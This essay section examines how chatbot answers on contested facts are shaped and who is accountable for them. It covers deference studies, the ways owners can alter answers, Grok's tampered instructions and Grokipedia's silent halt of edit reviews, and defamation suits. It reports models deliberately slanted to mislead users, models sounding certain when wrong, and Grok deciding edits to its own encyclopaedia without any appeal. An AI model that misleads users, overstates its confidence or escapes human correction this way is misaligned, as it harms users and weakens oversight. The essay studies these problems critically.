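Their paper is an argument, not an experiment, and they accept that showing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make people defer to it more. Their recommendation goes too far for contested claims, because readers can check some of a model's reasons, such as whether a gate in a photograph matches one in a video. The warning applies much better to a statement like "I weighed the studies carefully", which nobody can check.

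Sources are similarly limited because few people open them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click on a link to check them. In the experiments with slanted chatbots, participants could see citations, summaries of the articles and a panel showing the model's searches, but they still followed wrong verdicts. Since everyone had these features, the results can't show whether people would have made more mistakes without them. Sources may be more useful in public. When one user opened Grok's NBC link, everyone else in the thread could learn that it didn't match, whereas in a private chat only the user could notice an error.

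Warnings about the model's motives don't seem to make people much more careful. *Just the Facts* (2026), by some of the researchers behind the conspiracy experiments, tested two changes to a model that argued against conspiracy theories. The model reduced belief by 9.1 points when people knew that it would try to persuade them, and by 11.6 points when it had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither change made a detectable difference compared with the usual version, which suggests that people are persuaded mainly by the evidence. Relying on the evidence is sensible when it is accurate but leaves people vulnerable when it isn't.

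Stated confidence could help more if it reflects how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. It labels 70 answers "sure", 2 of which are wrong, and the other 30 "unsure", 8 of which are wrong. A reader who checks only the 30 unsure answers can find 8 of the 10 errors. If the model sounds equally sure of everything, a reader who checks 30 answers at random will find about 3. But He and colleagues cite research showing that models tend to sound certain even when they are wrong.

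Readers also have to interpret uncertainty correctly. Many people apparently took "Unverifiable", one of the slanted chatbots' possible answers, to mean "probably false", although it should have left their trust roughly unchanged. After that answer, trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 points in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in the first but rose by 0.19 in the second. A chatbot that says nobody has confirmed a report yet should therefore add that this is normal so soon after the event.

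### Judging alone and following the model

These results weaken the case for having a model give the strongest argument for each side and letting readers decide. Standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. If the two effects added up, hearing both arguments would leave someone's belief only one point lower, even though nearly all the theories were false. Letting the two sides answer each other may work better, since debates between AI advisers improved people's accuracy compared with a single adviser.

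Readers have some ability to tell true claims from false ones on their own. Participants in the headline experiments trusted false headlines less than true ones before they spoke to any chatbot. People can also do better when prompted to stop and think. Glauser describes advertisements that asked social media users to consider whether a post was accurate before sharing it. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the advertisements reduced such sharing by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. The effects were small, but the advertisements were cheap and didn't require anyone to decide which posts were false.

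The results show that people who would rather follow the model can benefit a lot if it is accurate, even if they don't share its apparent politics. They also show that finding its explanations convincing is not a good reason to think it is accurate. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to ignore the estimate because the machine is still running after the estimated time. Someone with a false belief about thimerosal may never get that kind of feedback.

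A company that wants to know whether its explanations are sound has to test them against evidence. It can't rely on satisfaction ratings, since people rated the misleading model's arguments more highly. An accurate chatbot could also make its explanations easier to check by saying less. In *Just the Facts*, telling the model to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, without detectably weakening its effect on conspiracy beliefs.

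## Who controls the models and who answers for their errors

People often believe a chatbot's verdicts even when they are wrong, so whoever can change the verdicts has some power over what users believe. The company that owns the model usually has this power, but a government, a business that builds on the model or a single employee sometimes has it too.

### Five ways to change an answer

A model learns most of what it knows from its training data, so the company that owns it can influence its answers by choosing that data. People or other models then score sample answers, and training on these scores makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. Once the model is in use, the company puts system instructions, which users usually can't see, before each question. If the model searches the web, the company can also choose which sites it uses. Filters can block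 a question or an answer.

| Point of control | Example of a change | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out newspapers that criticise a government | Very little, unless the company publishes the data |
| Feedback | Rewarding answers that treat a dispute as settled | A slant in the answers, but rarely its cause |
| System instructions | Telling the model how to answer one political question | The text, if the company publishes it or the model repeats it |
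| Search sources | Dropping one side's news outlets | The sites the model cites, but not the ones it ignored |
| Filters | Refusing questions about a head of state | Refusals |

A model's instructions and sources are the easiest things to change. He et al. turned GPT-5.1 into a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning one by changing only these.

An outsider can look for slant in a model's answers by asking about politicians from different parties in the same words, or by asking one question in two languages. This shows that the answers differ but not why, and it takes many questions. If an owner altered a model's answers to 2% of political questions, someone who asked ten would have only an 18% chance of getting an altered answer, and probably wouldn't recognise it. An auditor who asked 200 would have a 98% chance, but would still need older answers for comparison.

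### Grok and "white genocide"

On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the country is exterminating its white minority. One question came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI, which makes Grok, said that an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's code review, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

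Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", the news site SpaceDaily reported. That made people suspicious, but it doesn't show that he ordered the change. Even if xAI's account is accurate, one person could change overnight what Grok told the public.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor the bot around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. On that occasion, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

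Publishing the instructions helped only partly. In July 2025, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then removed that line. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their instructions (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Someone who had read the line in advance could hardly have predicted the result, so outsiders need to test a model's answers as well as read its instructions.

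The May change was also unusually easy to spot, because Grok raised the subject in conversations about baseball. If the change had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Musk's company controls both the chatbot Grok and Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes. Musk launched the encyclopaedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". It began with 885,279 entries (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025, *What did Elon change?*) and now has more than 6 million.

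According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, Musk said he had asked xAI to have Grok go through the top million Wikipedia articles, fix their mistakes and add context. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), a PolitiFact article, found that many Grokipedia entries copied Wikipedia almost entirely. Where the two differed, Grokipedia had more errors and worse sources.

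Wikipedia's critics would dispute who gets to decide which sources are worse. Its co-founder Larry Sanger thinks partisan bias explains why its editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes the reforms Sanger wants. Wikipedia would drop its "source blacklists", name its anonymous arbitrators and allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on abortion. Parallel articles make some sense for a dispute about values, but for a factual question, such as where the Minab video was filmed, they would just let each side keep its own answer.

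Wikipedia and Grokipedia differ most in how they handle corrections. Almost a million people a year edit Wikipedia, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), and anyone can read their changes and arguments. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. In the early months, each decision typically took about three minutes. By early 2026, Grok was also making most of the suggestions it reviewed.

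DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggested edits to Grokipedia had waited more than six weeks for review. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public, but that suggestion stalled too. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found about 13,000 still waiting and no decision more recent than late April. They also compared archived copies of roughly 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

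Factual corrections made up 97% of the suggestions, and Grok had previously accepted about three-quarters of those, so spam doesn't seem to explain the halt. The log of past decisions was also unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, it listed many accepted edits as rejected, although the changes had apparently gone into the articles.

When DiResta and Robertson published this in August 2026, they couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a big revision of Grokipedia or had given up on it. Either way, a person with a false biography there had nobody to appeal to. Such errors can also spread because other AI systems use the site as a source. One analysis found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

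Wikipedia's editors can be wrong or biased too, and a determined group can dominate an article, but readers can see their edits. Wikipedia's licence also lets anyone copy the articles and start a rival site, as Musk did.

### Governments that define neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

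The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protection against ideologies that bias AI and make it less accurate. A simpler argument for the order is that a government may decide what it buys, and companies can still sell models with any politics they like to other customers.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It uses the word "woke" only in the title of Trump's order, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes it as more like rules for high-risk contracts. At a minimum, agencies must get a summary of the model's training or testing, the developer's acceptable use policy, help for users and a way to report biased answers. They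 can also ask about training choices that affect accuracy, system instructions, filters and tests for bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The guidance's list covers most of the points where an owner can change an answer, so it is a good basis for disclosure rules. But vendors give this information to agencies, and the guidance doesn't require either to publish it. The list also lacks a question about changes made to please the US government, although agencies can ask what a company changed to comply with other governments' regulations.

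Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A more basic objection is that the government decides what counts as a dogma. The order names DEI and no other ideology, so it favours one side of a dispute in which models are required to stay neutral. Companies that want federal contracts have a reason to guess what officials want to hear, and it may be cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate one for the government.

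China's rules go much further because they apply to chatbots offered to the public. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers test their models with two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of one set and no more than 5% of the other, so it can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

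The Chinese government says its measures protect national security and the public interest, and they also ban false and harmful information. Critics object that rules about values end up determining factual answers. A model can hardly satisfy the censors if it gives a full account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

There is some evidence that Chinese models answer differently. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI works for a rival government, and its comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of different training data. Training data may matter a lot. The *Nature* study that found models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when asked in Chinese suggests that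 a state can influence a model by controlling what people publish in its language, even if a foreign company builds the model.

### Suing over a false answer

It seems fair that whoever controls a model's answers should be responsible for the harm those answers cause. So far, people have mostly tested this idea through defamation law, which covers false statements that damage the reputation of a person or company.

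American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this protection wouldn't cover a company whose model makes up an accusation, because the company helped create it. But plaintiffs still have to meet the ordinary requirements for defamation, which has been difficult.

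Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes a case in which ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was a defendant in a lawsuit and had been accused of fraud. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had warned users that it could be wrong, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this answer would probably be false. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, June 2026) reported that the early cases were still struggling.

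A month later, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) let a similar case continue. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including claims that he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol and had a criminal conviction. Google doesn't argue that the statements are true. As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible within Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Starbuck says he warned Google's lawyers twice before the statements appeared, so Adams thought he might be able to prove this. Adams postponed considering Google's disclaimers because the court had no evidence yet of what users had seen.

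Starbuck's other evidence includes chatbot output allegedly stating that the chatbot had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot that he accused of constantly lying. Adams called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't reject it before seeing any evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) also discusses this attempt to use a chatbot's output against its maker.

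Google's objection is good. In 2025 Grok told a user that its creators had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", which was roughly right, but a model can just as easily describe instructions it never received. A company's records are much better evidence, and a lawsuit can force it to hand them over. Starbuck's case may therefore reveal more about how Google controls its models than an outsider could learn by questioning them.

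Several other cases are unresolved:

- James Keene, whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, served 17 months for a marijuana offence. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving life for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal in September 2026 and rejected two others, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. Keene then amended his complaint to allege that the false claims had continued into late September, Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports.
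- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, wants more than $100 million because an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The case went back to a state court in January 2026.

Claims Journal (2026) notes that Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped the case. The two sides had settled, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement gave one aggrieved person some influence over a model that millions of others use, without any ruling on whether he was right about its bias.

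### German courts and Google's own words

German courts have been quicker to hold Google responsible. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered AI Overviews that associated two publishers with scams. The model had confused them with other companies, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection. The publishers had sent Google a legal letter in February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later.

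The court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the model had evaluated the sources and combined them in new wording, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

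Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that a court in Aachen followed this reasoning in September. Google's AI Mode had linked an uninvolved doctor to a real criminal case. The doctor explained the mistake to Google in August, but Google declined to act.

The law isn't settled in Germany either. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule, and in June a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a new kind of search result in a trademark dispute. The overview in that dispute had repeated its sources accurately, so the decision may be compatible with the Munich ruling. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider a related case from Hamm.

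According to Mealey's (*Google*, 2026), Google made a similar argument about disclaimers in Keene's case, telling the judge that ordinary users wouldn't think AI Overviews conveyed facts. A company can't consistently say that in court while encouraging people to rely on the same answers. If the argument is correct, it is a strong reason not to defer to those answers.

### Publishers, professionals and missing plaintiffs

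A newspaper is liable for its own words too, but an editor usually reads an article before printing it, so a court can ask what the editor knew. Nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so warnings matter a lot in these cases. Once someone has told the company about a specific falsehood, it can no longer say it didn't know.

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients reasonable care. If they fail to provide it, they can lose their licences, and a client can sue them without having to prove that the advice damaged anyone's reputation. People ask chatbots for the same kind of advice, but no licensing body can strike off a chatbot. Koskinen's concern that nobody can vouch for the results of AI in science also applies here.

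Defamation law can't fill this gap, because most false answers to contested claims don't defame anyone. When Grok misidentified footage from Minab as footage from Peshawar, no person or company could sue for damage to their reputation. A false answer about thimerosal might lead thousands of people to skip a vaccine without giving anyone a defamation claim.

Stronger liability might also lead companies that fear lawsuits to have their models refuse questions about people who are quick to sue, even when the damaging answer is true. Requiring companies to correct specific errors after a warning would carry less of that risk, provided they could reject complaints that were wrong.

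### Experts, crowds and courts can be captured too

Defenders of AI models can fairly reply that other authorities can be captured too. Drug companies pay for research, and politicians choose many judges. On Community Notes, campaigners organise raters, and X's own AI writers produce many of the notes being rated. The important questions are how outsiders can detect capture and what they can do about it.

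| Authority | Rivals | Published record | Appeal | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Several companies | Some instructions and tests, but few answers | Complaint forms, and courts in a few cases | Users can leave, but only the owner can withdraw or retrain the model |
| Experts | Other research teams, often abroad | Papers and sometimes data | Replies, corrections and retractions | Employers and licensing bodies |
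| Community Notes | Fact-checkers and chatbots | Notes, ratings and the algorithm | More ratings | Writers and raters can lose privileges, but X sets the rules |
| Courts | Usually none for the people in a case | Judgments and much of the evidence | Higher courts | Difficult, to protect judges from pressure |

Competition seems to be the strongest check on AI models, because users can switch chatbots in seconds. But a user has to suspect a problem before switching, and models from different companies make many of the same errors. A large customer such as the US government can also pressure all the companies at once.

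The biggest gap in accountability for AI models is the lack of a published record of their answers. A critic can reread a toxicologist's paper ten years later and find the mistake, but most chatbot answers are private and the model may be gone within a year. Missing records also make appeals harder, as the European bodies that review platforms' decisions have found.

It is also easier to take control of a model quickly than of a field of experts. To change what toxicologists say about thimerosal, someone would have to win over hundreds of people in different countries, many of whom would readily expose the attempt. Changing what Grok said about South Africa took one edit to its instructions. But xAI could undo that edit almost as fast, while doctors took years to accept that bacteria cause ulcers.

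That speed protects users only if somebody outside the company can see that something has changed. Companies could publish a dated log of changes to instructions, search sources and filters, and let outsiders ask the same contested questions before and after each change. An owner could still leave a change out of the log, but that would mean asking employees to falsify a public record, and they are more likely to object to that than to editing a line of instructions.
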